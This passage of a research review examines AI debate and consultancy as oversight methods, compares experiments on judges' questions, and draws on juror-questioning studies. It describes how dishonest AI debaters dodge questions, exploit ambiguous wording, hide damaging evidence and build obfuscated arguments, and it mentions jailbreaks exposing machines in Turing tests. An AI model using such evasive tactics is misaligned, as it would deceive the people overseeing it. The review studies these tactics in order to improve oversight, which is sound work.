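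Parkhouse and Ormerod also describe a dispute about a review of techniques that make lying mentally harder, including unexpected questions. The review reported 71% accuracy with these techniques, compared with 56% for standard interviews. Levine and others pointed out that it had mixed human verdicts with statistical classifications of the transcripts. When the two were separated, human verdicts were 62% accurate and statistical classifications were 78% accurate. A judge who questions an AI may therefore do better to have a program compare the answers than to rely on their own impression.

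It's doubtful whether surprise would work on an AI model. *Learning to Lie*, a study of 42 people, suggests that practising a particular lie makes it easier to tell, and that the answers may eventually look truthful. A model in training would meet the same kinds of question thousands of times, so they would probably stop being unexpected. Separating the two witnesses seems more promising, because it relies on keeping information from them rather than on mental strain.

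### Trying to identify a machine

In a Turing test, the machine's task is to mislead the questioner. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran one in 2025 and published it as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each interrogator had five-minute text conversations with a person and an AI model at the same time, then decided which was the person. When Jones and Bergen told GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular human persona, interrogators chose it over the real person 73% of the time.

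Interrogators mostly made small talk, such as asking about personal details or the other party's day. Those who said something bizarre, or tried a "jailbreak" (a message meant to make a model ignore its instructions), identified the machine most accurately. Small talk is a poor test because a language model has learned from vast amounts of it and can easily make up a plausible account of its day. When a jailbreak works, it exposes the machine because a person would have no hidden instructions to abandon.

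The unusual questions may not have caused the better verdicts, because interrogators chose their own approach, and those who knew to try a jailbreak may have known more about AI models in general. Developers can also train models to resist jailbreaks, after which these questions lose their value.

### Questions for an earlier copy

A person who has just heard a damaging question can change what they claim to have meant by an earlier statement. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how often this happened in human debates they ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. The debates were about short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. They wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time, but found the debates unreliable even when very able judges spent about an hour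 on them and could interact with the debaters.

At first, dishonest debaters avoided answering questions. When an honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice froze unevenly, the opponent pretended not to understand and replied with another question. In response, Barnes and colleagues tightened the rules so that each round focused on one disputed step of the previous argument. Dishonest debaters then began to exploit ambiguous wording.

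One of their simple examples concerns prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but a debater claims there are five: three up to 5, and two between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, the second count is right, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the second count should be one. The debater can defend whichever step the opponent attacks by choosing the meaning of "between" that makes that step correct.

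The same thing happened with the ice problem. One debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. The ice alone does displace more water, but the ice and air together do not, and their total displacement determines whether the water spills. The honest debater could explain this, but the rules limited objections to 250 characters, and judges found the explanation hard to follow.

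Barnes and colleagues addressed this problem with cross-examination. The system saves a copy of each debater whenever it makes a statement. Later, the opponent can ask that copy what it meant and show the judge the reply. The copy doesn't know which step the opponent wants to attack, so it can't choose the meaning that avoids the attack. The opponent can attack the count of two if the copy says that "between" excludes 5, or the addition if it says that "between" includes 5.

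If the copy chooses a meaning at random, the opponent can put the same question to about ten copies. When each copy picks one of two meanings at random, the chance that all ten agree is 1 in 512, and the judge can use any disagreement as evidence. As in the graph test, the liar fails because the questioner keeps a piece of information secret. In theory, this extends what debate can settle from problems solvable with a modest amount of memory (a class called PSPACE) to the much larger class NEXP, in which even a proof of the answer may be exponentially long. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

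The opponent, who knows the subject, thinks of the question here, so the judge doesn't have to. But a supervisor without an opposing debater could borrow the method by asking several separate copies of a model to fill in the same detail. This would catch only details that the model had not already settled when the copies were made. The supervisor would also need to compare the results with those from honest models, whose copies sometimes disagree too. One reader of the proposal similarly objected that a debater could ask something so obscure that honest copies would answer it differently.

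Experimenters cannot copy a person, so Barnes and colleagues suggested substitutes. In one, which they had not tested, a teammate leaves the room and later answers on the basis of the debate up to the disputed statement. UK AISI lists replicating the benefit of cross-examination with people as an open problem, and notes that Michael and colleagues did not use cross-examination.

### When no short question finds the flaw

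All these methods require someone to know what to question. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both debaters know is wrong, although neither knows which step is wrong. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Barnes had encountered this problem while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt further. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, because a difference would make a perpetual motion machine possible, but could not find the mistake in the argument.

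Such arguments are easy to construct. To defend a false claim *F*, the debater picks another statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. Exactly one of these assertions is false, but nobody knows which. The debater then defends each in the same way, using new statements of unknown truth. This produces four assertions, one of them false, and after ten levels there are 1,024. An honest opponent who has to guess which half to challenge at each level has a 1/1024 chance of reaching the false one, the same chance of success that a liar has in ten rounds of the graph test.

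A judge learns very little from almost any question about a long argument that may contain a single flaw. Someone who thinks a 1,024-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one flaw can expect to gain only about 0.0005 bits by checking a random step, because even the flawed argument would pass nearly every check. Asking the honest debater to point out the error doesn't help either, because the reply is "I don't know, but there must be one", and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

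Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. An honest debater can use a standard test to show that it has factors. The dishonest debater says that it has no factor below some number *X* and none above it. One of these statements is false, but to say which, the honest debater would have to know roughly where the factors are. A judge might still notice that searching for factors is much harder than checking the test, so Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice. They were more worried by the physics puzzles. As far as they could tell, for every puzzle they could construct a flawed argument that looked just like an honest one.

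Some honest arguments can't be made short enough to check completely. An expert often relies on intuitions from long experience, and explaining them to a layperson takes many steps. In the honest arguments Barnes and Christiano wrote out, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the right side. They considered this unreasonable to expect.

### Giving odds instead of finding the error

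In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose a protocol in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of them, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and breaks it down in turn. This repeats until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge. The prover earns points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's error, with more points for larger errors.

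Suppose the prover offers ten claims, one of them false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks will probably be true, so the estimator is off by only 0.1, and by about 0.01 if the prover does the same with that claim. The prover gains almost nothing, because it can't exploit the estimator's uncertainty without knowing where the error is. An honest prover who knows that all ten claims are true can do better if the estimator calls them doubtful, because it can pick the one with the worst estimate and defend it all the way down to the human judge.

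The estimator can also defeat some correct arguments. If a conclusion requires all ten claims to be true, small doubts about each add up to serious doubt about the conclusion. Honest provers therefore need arguments that are *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts cannot greatly change the probability of the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. There would still be a majority even if a sixth of all the studies were worthless. A mathematical proof that fails if any line is wrong is not stable, and they suggest that software could check such proofs instead.

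If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects a true claim, but it doesn't reward a false one. This guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so it covers what training will encourage and not any single verdict. The computation the estimator needs also grows exponentially with the number of claims in each round, so that number has to stay small. A July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the earlier preprint's definition of stability. When UK AISI wrote its agenda, nobody had tested the protocol empirically.

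The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) returns to asking questions. It covers the same stable problems, but the second AI either wins the debate by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, or picks one of the smaller claims at random to examine. Suppose the first AI says that a majority of published papers, two thirds, support some claim. If there is no majority, it must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those it listed as supportive. Checking one of the listed papers at random has at least a one in four chance of exposing the lie, and ten independent checks would miss it less than 6% of the time.

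If the first AI says instead that 50 papers out of 99 are supportive, one misdescribed paper could reverse the result, and a random check might find it only one time in 50. Under this protocol, the second AI can win by pointing that out. The liar therefore has to make an argument that would contain many errors if its conclusion were false, and a random question can expose that kind of argument.

This guarantee applies to each question separately, and honesty is each AI's best strategy whatever the other does. Arguments with several levels need more checks. If a lie has a one in four chance of exposure at each of three levels, a single run finds it one time in 64. Repeating the run still takes far less work than examining all 970,299 claims at the bottom of an argument with 99 branches at each level. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking for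 verdicts can do substantially better on these problems. But they treat those verdicts as correct by definition, so a judge who misreads the final claim would still give the wrong side the win.

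## What judges' questions have added to debate and consultancy

Khan and colleagues ran the one experiment that directly compared debates in which a human judge could ask questions (interactive) with debates in which the judge could not (static). Judges chose the right answer about 88% of the time in both. Khan and colleagues call this surprising, because a judge who can ask questions should be able to steer the debate towards whatever they are most unsure about.

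### Two chances to ask

Khan and colleagues hired 30 fluent English speakers at $35 an hour. In a week of training, each person judged 24 practice questions, six of them as interactive debates, and saw the correct answer after each one. They then judged 24 harder questions without seeing the answers. The researchers dropped anyone who often disagreed with the other judges or wrote poor explanations, leaving 21. They ignored accuracy when deciding whom to drop, so that the method would not depend on knowing the right answers.

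The team assigned 153 of 200 suitable questions about science-fiction stories to earlier trials and kept 47 for the final test. Judges answered these under a mix of static debate, interactive debate, static consultancy and interactive consultancy. The experts were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. The system generated 16 versions of each speech and used the one that another copy of the model rated most persuasive. Each judge got a newly generated transcript, even when several had the same question. The judges gave 953 verdicts and did not find out which were right.

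An interactive debate had three rounds, and after each of the first two, the judge could write a message that both debaters saw. The debaters were instructed to answer questions "in a way that most supports your argument".

There were about 240 debates of each kind, so the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is roughly six percentage points either way. It may be wider, because the same judges and questions recur. Judges got 12% of debates wrong, so six points would be half of their errors. The experiment makes a very large benefit unlikely, but judges' questions could have prevented a third of the errors without the test detecting it.

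In a larger test with 400 questions, GPT-4-Turbo questioned both debaters between rounds, and several models then judged the finished transcripts. These judges were less accurate than they had been on debates without questions. One possible reason is the limit of 150 words a round. A debater who used 60 of them to answer a pointless question had less room for their own argument.

### Questioning a lone expert

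Judges got 22% of verdicts wrong in consultancy, nearly twice the error rate in debate. They questioned the consultant themselves in interactive sessions, while GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions in static ones. Khan and colleagues found no significant difference in judges' performance between the two settings. Accuracy in debate was the same in both, but debate's lead over consultancy was clearer in the static setting (p = 0.001) than in the interactive one (p = 0.048), which is a slight hint that consultancy went a little better when judges asked their own questions.

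This comparison didn't include consultancy without questions, so it can't show what questions add. It does suggest that judges lose little by leaving the questions to a model, because judges who could only read GPT-4-Turbo's questions did about as well as judges who could follow up on their own doubts.

Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds from one to six and found that AI judges became more accurate with more rounds in consultancy, but not in debate. The one-round consultancy, which ends after the consultant's opening speech, is the closest thing to a consultancy without questions. With more questioning, consultants became less persuasive whether they were right or wrong, but the wrong ones must have become less persuasive by a larger amount, since overall accuracy rose. Each extra round also gave the judge more of the story to read, so the questions may not account for all of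 the improvement.

Khan and colleagues read all 161 sessions that ended in a wrong verdict and looked for the causes. The table lists the main ones, and an error could have more than one.

| Cause of the error | Share of consultancy errors | Share of debate errors |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a wrong consultant | 74% | – |
| Correct expert chose poor quotations | 13% | 67% |
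| Correct debater did not answer the opponent's arguments | – | 26% |
| Quotations could not easily show the right answer | 5% | 26% |
| Judge misread the session or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |
| Judge trusted a wrong consultant who had no plausible evidence | 14% | – |
| Correct expert did not address the judge's question | 3% | 5% |

In the largest group of consultancy errors, judges often asked for evidence against the consultant's answer. The consultant avoided the damaging passages and quoted others that seemed to support the answer. A consultant with the right answer would have had no damaging passages to show, so when a consultant said there were none, the judge could not tell whether that was true.

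Suppose a judge asks a consultant for evidence against the consultant's own answer. A consultant whose answer is wrong hides this evidence 80% of the time, and one whose answer is right has none to show 95% of the time. If the consultant offers none, a judge who was 50% confident that the answer was right should become only 54% confident. The question's expected information gain is about 0.04 bits, about a seventh of the gain from requesting a specific quotation in the asteroid example, though it sounds searching.

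In the study by Michael and colleagues, where most of the experts were student debaters, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The human consultants also obscured the relevant evidence in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong. Debates were 68% as long as consultancies and revealed 61% as much of the story. Judges could ask questions in both protocols, so the ten-point gap shows how much having an opponent added to questioning. The experiment had no static debates, in which judges can't ask questions, so it doesn't show how much questioning added to debate.

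A consultancy gave these judges less information than one good question might have. Dishonest consultants succeeded 40% of the time, so honest ones must have convinced about 88% of their judges to bring overall accuracy to 74%. Judges were therefore only 2.2 times as likely to side with a consultant who was right as with one who was wrong. Someone who knew only the verdict would gain about 0.19 bits of information about the correct answer from a consultancy and 0.37 from a debate.

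### Debate without questions against consultancy with them

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on real scientific and technical topics. Participants chose between two statements before and after copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for them over three rounds, in speeches of up to 100 words. In one pair, the statements were that the supercomputer Frontier became the first public exascale computer in 2022, which is true, and that it became the first petascale one, which would be a thousand times slower. The 92 people in the main debate condition could only read the speeches, while the 80 in consultancy could also ask questions.

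| | Debate without questions | Consultancy with questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 of 54 people | 16 of 39 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 of 38 people | 18 of 41 people |
| Average confidence before (out of 100) | 58 | 57 |
| Average confidence after (out of 100) | 68 | 73 |

Carro and colleagues do not say explicitly who wrote the questions for the human participants' consultants. But they describe consultancy as a format in which the judge asks questions, and they report in an appendix that the sessions ran on the platform they used for live chat, so participants probably typed their own.

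Consultancy changed more minds than debate did, but in the wrong direction as often as the right one, as would happen if consultants were equally persuasive on either side. For example, if 70% of people end up agreeing with a consultant who is right half the time, 70% of people are right when the consultant is right and 30% when the consultant is wrong, which averages to 50%. The replies to participants' questions don't seem to have helped them tell a right consultant from a wrong one.

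These consultants had a large advantage over those in the story experiments because no software checked their quotations. A participant who asked for proof got another confident, unverified paragraph. Khan and colleagues, discussing the limits of their own work, warn that without verified evidence, an expert defending a wrong answer could make up a story in which it is right.

The samples are also small. The margin of error on the change in accuracy after consultancy runs from a loss of about 17 points to a gain of about 12, so questioning may have helped somewhat. The debate group started below 50% accuracy, and some of its improvement may be regression to the mean after an unlucky start. But people who began with the wrong answer were about three times as likely to switch as people who began with the right one, and random switching is unlikely to produce that difference.

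According to Carro and colleagues, debate did better than consultancy with questions in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton and colleagues, as it had in the study by Rahman and colleagues. This is further evidence that questioning one expert is a poor substitute for hearing a second. The questions may still have made judges in consultancy more accurate than they would have been without them.

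In the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people did benefit from questioning an AI model. But nobody had assigned that model a wrong answer to defend. People could also combine its replies with their own knowledge of the subject, which a judge who has never seen the story can't do.

### Four premises

The argument that questions should help a judge has four premises, and a question doesn't help if any of them fails. First, some uncertainty that more evidence could resolve must remain after the experts have spoken. Second, the judge must be able to identify that uncertainty and ask about it. Third, an expert must give a reply that depends on which answer is right. Fourth, the judge must interpret the reply correctly.

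Debates still leave judges with uncertainty that their questions could reduce. In Khan and colleagues' debates, pooling the verdicts of up to six judges on the same question raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%, so debate could settle nearly all the questions. In about 8% of debates, the judge went wrong after the debater defending the correct answer had chosen poor quotations, and often the story contained a passage that would have decided the matter. In the human debates of Michael and colleagues, 46% of errors involved an honest debater who had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Judges sometimes felt that they lacked information, and seven of the 16 whom Khan and colleagues surveyed between trials said that more than three rounds would be useful.

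However, a question can improve accuracy only in a session that would otherwise end in the wrong verdict. Such sessions make up at most 12% of these debates, compared with 22% of consultancies.

It is harder to say whether judges can find the missing evidence, because Khan and colleagues did not grade the judges' questions. Judges in consultancy often knew that they needed contrary evidence but not which passage to ask for. Michael and colleagues' judges sometimes didn't notice that they had anything left to ask. In 33% of the debate errors, the judge ended the session after a single round or right after switching answers. Judges who stopped after one round never received a reply to a question about the arguments, and those who stopped right after switching gave neither debater a chance to challenge their new reasoning. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds partly to prevent such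 early stopping, but their judges still gained nothing from being able to speak.

The third premise fails most clearly in consultancy, where the expert who has the damaging evidence also wants to hide it. In debate, debaters arguing for the correct answer rarely ignored the judge. Ignoring the judge contributed to 5% of all debate errors, or perhaps 10% of the errors in interactive debates, since static debates had no questions to ignore. More often, the debater had not found the right passage, and a question helps with that only if it prompts the debater to look again in the right place.

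An expert also can't reveal what it doesn't know. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, found that debate helps only when the debaters classify answers better than the judge does. The same limit should apply to judges' questions.

The form of the reply also affects how accurately a judge decides. Khan and colleagues gave an AI judge transcripts with only quotations, only arguments, or both. Accuracy was highest with quotations alone and lowest with arguments alone, because free prose made it easier for an expert with the wrong answer to lie. Human judges may differ, but the result suggests that a judge should use questions to get passages from the text and be wary of asking for explanations.

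Finally, judges make mistakes when they read the replies. Misreading or overlooking evidence contributed to a quarter of the debate errors that Khan and colleagues examined. In the consultancies of Carro and colleagues, confidence rose by 16 points out of 100 while accuracy fell slightly, so participants were treating replies of little or no value as evidence. In another condition, people discussed a debate in small groups after reading it, and their confidence also rose, from 66 to 71, while accuracy stayed at about 62%.

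Weaker AI judges can be much worse at reading debates. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, was right 68% of the time when the debater for the true statement spoke first and 27% when that debater spoke second. A good question would not much help a judge this sensitive to speaking order.

Even if all the premises are partly true, the benefit can be very small. About 8 debates in 100 go wrong after a poor choice of quotations. As a guess, the judge might ask about the right point in half of these, the debater might then find the passage two thirds of the time, and the judge might read it correctly three quarters of the time. At those rates, 2 of the 8 debates would come out right instead, raising accuracy from 88% to 90%. An experiment would need about 3,800 debates of each kind to have a good chance of detecting that gain, which is 16 times as many as Khan and colleagues had.

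### Why questions made no difference in debate

Small numbers are therefore enough to explain the null result. They don't explain why the benefit would be so small, but three other explanations might.

One explanation is that the opponent in a debate already does what a judge's questions would do, because the opponent wants to show the judge the passages that a dishonest consultant would hide. Khan and colleagues told each debater to list the biggest flaws in the opponent's argument before writing a second speech. Following this instruction, one debater pointed out that Eddie's lesson on isotopes took place at dinner. The explanation also fits the finding that extra rounds helped AI judges in consultancy but not in debate. But it is incomplete, because in 26% of debate errors the correct debater had not responded adequately to the opponent's arguments, and a judge could have asked for that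 response.

Another possibility is that the debaters were too weak to give good answers. Khan and colleagues conclude that the debaters' skill limited accuracy, and human judges did even worse when the debaters were Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5. Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 played the experts, although judges could question it in both. Their judges' questions evidently did not make up for a weak opponent. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4-Turbo, so this problem may have shrunk. Questions could become more or less useful as a result, because a better debater would find the passage a judge asks for but would also be more likely to have quoted it already.

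Judges may also have asked poor questions. They practised in only a handful of interactive debates, and once training ended they could not learn which of their questions had worked. People who invent their own questions in games also tend to ask mediocre ones. The AI questioner may have had a similar problem. Its instructions suggested asking about suspicious points, flawed reasoning and unverified quotations. These all concern what a debater has already said, so they would not lead the questioner to evidence that nobody had mentioned.

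The opponent seems the most likely explanation of the three, because it also explains why consultancy produces so many errors that debate avoids. But the available results don't rule out the other two, and all three could be true at once.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

With AI debaters, an experimenter can test these explanations by saving a debate after the first round and continuing it in different ways. In one version, the experimenter would simply ask both sides to continue, in neutral wording. In another, the judge would write a question. In a third, the question would come from someone who had read the whole story and knew which passage showed the right answer. Because this last question might give the answer away, people who had not seen the debate would first try to guess the answer from the question's wording, and the experimenter would discard any question that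 let them succeed.

The neutral message and the judge's question would also be tested in debates where neither side may respond to the other. Such debates still present evidence for both answers, but nobody except the judge can challenge it. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of gains over the neutral message:

| Explanation | Judge's own question | Informed question | Judge's own question, no replies between debaters |
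|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents already raise the useful points | No gain | Little or no gain | Gain |
| Debaters are too weak to answer well | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Judges ask poor questions | No gain | Gain | No gain |
| The earlier sample was too small | Small gain | Gain | Gain |

If nothing helps, the experimenter could repeat the test with stronger debaters. A gain would then confirm that the first debaters were too weak. Debaters should also have a separate word allowance for replying to the message between rounds, whatever its content, so that answering a question does not use up words meant for their argument.

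Detecting an improvement from 88% to 93% would take about 540 verdicts in each of the five conditions, or 2,700 in total. This is realistic, since Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgements over their whole project. Smaller effects would need many more verdicts, but recording the judge's credence just before and after each reply would help by capturing shifts too small to change a verdict.

A second judge, who asked no questions, should also read each finished transcript. If the second judge does better than the first, the question drew out useful evidence and the first judge misread the reply. If neither does better than judges who saw only the neutral message, people who know the right answer could check whether the reply contained anything that should have changed the judges' minds.

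## Evidence from jurors who may question witnesses

Courts used something close to interactive debate long before AI researchers did. Jurors are laypeople who hear two opposed advocates and then decide, and some American courts also let them question witnesses. The juror therefore does the job of the judge in an AI debate, while the trial judge runs the proceedings. *Juror Questions During Trial* (Diamond, Rose and colleagues, 2006) cites a national survey in which judges and lawyers reported that jurors could ask questions in only 15% of state trials and 11% of federal ones.

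Opponents fear that jurors who ask questions will start arguing for one side. According to *The Current Debate on Juror Questions* (Mott, 2003), Minnesota's Supreme Court ended the practice in criminal trials in 2002 because it threatened the juror's role. The court overturned a conviction because it could not determine what effect the jurors' questions had had. Researchers have also had difficulty determining the effect of jurors' questions.

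### How a question reaches a witness

Arizona's rules give jurors in civil trials the right to submit written, unsigned questions. When the lawyers have finished with a witness, the judge checks whether the jury has any questions and discusses them with both lawyers out of the jury's hearing. If a question is proper, the judge reads it to the witness, sometimes after rewording it, and the lawyers may follow up. When one juror asked whether a plaintiff's stamina had returned to its old level, the judge reworded the question to cover only what the witness had observed.

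Judges tell jurors at the start that the law rules out some questions, and that they should not guess why a question was ruled out or what the answer would have been. Dann, Hans and Kaye (2004), in *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension*, quote a Vermont trial judge who also told jurors not to put opinions in their questions, explain why they were asking, or try to help either side.

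This screening keeps questions fair and lawful, but it doesn't select the informative ones. For instance, jurors in car accident cases often want to know which driver the police ticketed. The answer would be useful evidence, since the officer has no stake in the case. Trial judges may still have to refuse the question, partly because jurors might adopt the officer's opinion instead of forming their own.

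### Trials assigned at random

Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod tested letting jurors question witnesses in real courts. In *Increasing Jurors' Participation In Trials* (1988), they randomly chose which of 67 Wisconsin trials would allow questions, then gave questionnaires to the jurors, judges and lawyers. They followed this with a national experiment, described in *Trial Complexity* (1994), which covered 75 civil and 85 criminal trials under 103 judges in 33 states. The table combines the main results of the two experiments, drawing on summaries by Mott and by Dann and colleagues.

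| Expected effect of allowing questions | Did it appear? |
|---|---|
| Jurors feel better informed | Yes |
| Lawyers learn what jurors find unclear | Somewhat in Wisconsin, little sign of it nationally |
| Questions bring out important evidence | No |
| Jurors are more satisfied with the trial | No |
| Jurors become advocates for a side | No |
| Jurors give too much weight to answers to their own questions | No |
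| Jurors resent it when the trial judge refuses a question | No |
| Lawyers are afraid to object to a juror's question | No |
| Questions disrupt the trial | No |

Trial judges were neutral about letting jurors question witnesses before they tried it and favourable afterwards. Lawyers had moderate objections at first and also became more favourable, though defence lawyers were more sceptical than prosecutors.

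These results are weaker evidence than they appear, for both benefits and harms, because jurors asked so few questions. *Methods of conveying information to jurors*, a Scottish Government research review, reports that jurors submitted 88 questions in the 33 Wisconsin trials that allowed them. Lawyers objected to 15 and the judges upheld every objection, so at most 73 questions reached a witness, or about two per trial. It also reports that in the national experiment, jurors asked nothing in 20 of the 71 trials that allowed questions. Heuer and Penrod were really testing the effect of permission to ask. If one trial in ten produced a question that mattered, their questionnaires would probably have missed it.

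Jurors ask more questions when judges remind them that they can. Diamond and colleagues describe a pilot project in the federal courts of the Seventh Circuit, which includes Chicago. In 20 trials, judges brought up questions again after the opening instructions, nearly always by inviting them after each witness, and jurors submitted an average of 29 per trial. In seven others, the judge mentioned questions only at the start, and nobody asked any. Only 38% of the jurors in those seven trials remembered that they had been allowed to ask. The judges chose their own procedure, so this was not an experiment, but the difference was large. Embarrassment can also keep jurors from asking. Of 361 jurors interviewed after trials in English criminal courts, 67% had wanted to ask something, and only half of those felt able to.

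### What Arizona jurors asked

Diamond and colleagues had much richer material, with recordings of both the testimony and the jury's deliberations in 50 civil trials in Tucson, mostly about car accidents and other injuries. Jurors submitted 829 questions, a median of ten per trial, and the trial judges allowed answers to 76% of them. Questions added 34 minutes to the average trial, including 15 minutes of private discussion between the trial judge and lawyers.

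| Kind of question | Share of the 829 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a claim against another source or standard | 42% | Did a scan show the injury that the expert said she could feel? |
| Background facts and definitions | 28% | When did you move to that address? |
| Motives and character | 17% | Why had you not fired this employee earlier? |
| Outlook for an injury | 4% | How much treatment will it need? |
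| Credentials and experience | 3% | How many such cases have you diagnosed? |
| Insurance, handling of the lawsuit, or unclear | 6% | What was the date of the deposition? |

More than a quarter of the questions were meant to clarify or fill gaps, while the largest group tested one account against something else, which Diamond and colleagues call cross-checking. This resembles asking a consultant for an exact quotation. A plaintiff will say that she is in pain whether or not she is exaggerating, but she doesn't control what the scan shows. In a case about an abusive colleague, a juror asked someone from the same office whether the defendant had ever yelled at anyone else.

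This is more encouraging than the evidence from games like Battleship, where players had no reason to distrust the answers. Without being trained to, jurors looked for evidence that a witness with a stake in the case would find hard to shape. But Diamond and colleagues classified questions by what they were about and did not estimate how well each answer would distinguish between the two sides' stories. Some cross-checks were probably weak. For example, a juror also asked about regular check-ups, which a whiplash victim and a malingerer might both be having.

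Jurors were also good at finding what was in dispute. In trials where the defendant admitted carelessness but denied causing harm, most questions were about causes and injuries. When only the amount of compensation was at issue, 88% of questions were about the damage. Jurors also did not simply defer to experts. Of the 257 questions they asked expert witnesses, 15 were about credentials or experience, and most of the rest were about the substance of the testimony. One juror asked an engineer how he could be sure a man had hit his shoulder without knowing the man's weight or sitting position.

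### Whether the questions favoured a side

Diamond and colleagues counted a question as argumentative if it tended to favour one side and either had a predictable answer or assumed that the witness had no good answer. For example, one juror asked a plaintiff who claimed to have been hit hard why they had waited a day before seeing a doctor. Sixty-nine questions, or 8.3%, were argumentative. Thirty of the 50 trials had none. The trial with the most had ten, and one juror probably wrote eight of them.

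A question with a predictable answer has little expected information gain, so this low figure is also a rough count of the questions that jurors wasted on making a point. But it does not measure bias in the choice of questions, because a juror who leans towards the plaintiff can favour that side with neutral wording, by asking only about things that would support the plaintiff if true. To detect that, researchers would need to know which way each juror was leaning at the time. In an exchange of views in Judicature (2016), an opponent of juror questions conceded that the problems had not shown up conspicuously in studies, but argued that they are hard to detect, which seems right.

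Letting jurors ask questions might also help one side even if the jurors are impartial. In a criminal trial the prosecution has to prove its case, so a gap in the evidence should benefit the defendant, and a juror's question may fill that gap. Lawyers seem to agree. *Recent Evaluative Research on Jury Trial Innovations* (Dann and Hans, 2004) reports that after a study of 239 criminal trials in Colorado, 90% of prosecutors favoured allowing questions, compared with 30% of defence lawyers. But only 16% of the trial judges thought the questions had helped the prosecution meet its burden. This concern mostly doesn't apply to an AI debate where neither answer has a burden of proof and the judge picks the likelier one.

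### Feeling informed and being right

Jurors explicitly mentioned only 11% of their questions while deliberating, though the answers may have influenced them in other ways. In one malpractice case, a patient blamed partial paralysis on a medical procedure, and the defence blamed an infection or other ailments. A juror asked how soon paralysis would appear after nerve damage, and the defence's expert replied that it would be immediate. The jurors returned to this answer three times, concluded that the symptoms had appeared too late for the procedure to be the cause, and found for the defendant.

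The question was excellent because the two explanations predicted different timing. But the answer came from a witness called by the side it helped, and the trial record can't show whether the verdict was correct. This is the main limit of all research in real courts, since in most cases nobody can know what the right verdict was, as Bornstein (2011) points out in *Jury Decision Making*. The Arizona study also had no comparison group, because all its jurors could ask questions.

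Researchers sometimes check verdicts against the trial judge's opinion of the case, but this is a crude measure of accuracy. Suppose judges are right 85% of the time, juries are right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree in 71% of cases. If asking questions made juries as accurate as judges, agreement would rise only to 74.5%, and an experiment would need about 2,500 trials in each group to have a good chance of detecting the change. In practice, the mistakes are not independent, because the judge hears the same answers as the jury. A misleading answer could make them agree more often while making both less accurate.

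Jurors' own reports are a poor guide to whether asking questions helps them understand the evidence. Dann and colleagues divided 480 people from a Delaware jury pool into 60 juries and showed them a filmed robbery trial in which two experts disagreed about DNA evidence. They randomly gave some juries various aids. Twenty juries could submit questions, which independent experts answered in writing. Three quarters of the jurors who asked something said the main benefit of asking questions was a better understanding of the evidence. But on a test of the science, juries that could ask questions and take notes scored no better than juries with no aids. Notebooks containing the experts' slides and a glossary did improve scores.

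Again, jurors who were allowed to ask questions asked few. The 160 jurors who could ask submitted 49 questions for the experts, and six of the 20 juries submitted none. Those who asked had taken an average of about 13 courses in mathematics and science, compared with nine for those who did not. Most of the jurors who stayed silent said they had no need to ask, and 8% said they did not understand the material well enough. Some of the jurors who most needed answers may therefore have understood too little to ask for them. This is worrying for AI oversight, where the gap in knowledge between the overseer and the AI may be far larger.

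The Scottish Government's review calls the evidence on juror questions limited and notes that the field studies are all American and took place some time ago. Experiments on AI debate have far less realistic stakes, but researchers can score the verdicts as right or wrong, which courts cannot do.

### From the courtroom to AI debate

AI debate already has the opposed advocates and the lay decider, and it could easily add the screening. A person or a third AI model could read each question before the debaters do and make the wording neutral. A loaded question reveals what the judge suspects, which helps a dishonest debater choose what to say next, but it helps an honest one too. The layperson in Irving and Askell's trial picked the liar because of a misunderstanding that the honest debater never learned about, and a screener who removed all signs of the judge's reasoning would make such mistakes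 more likely. It might be better to remove signs of which side the judge favours but leave in what the judge believes about the facts.

AI debate should not copy the court's procedure exactly. The trial judge shows each juror's question to both lawyers before it is asked, which does limited harm because the witness, rather than either lawyer, has to answer it. An AI debater is both advocate and witness, so seeing questions in advance would give a dishonest debater time to prepare.

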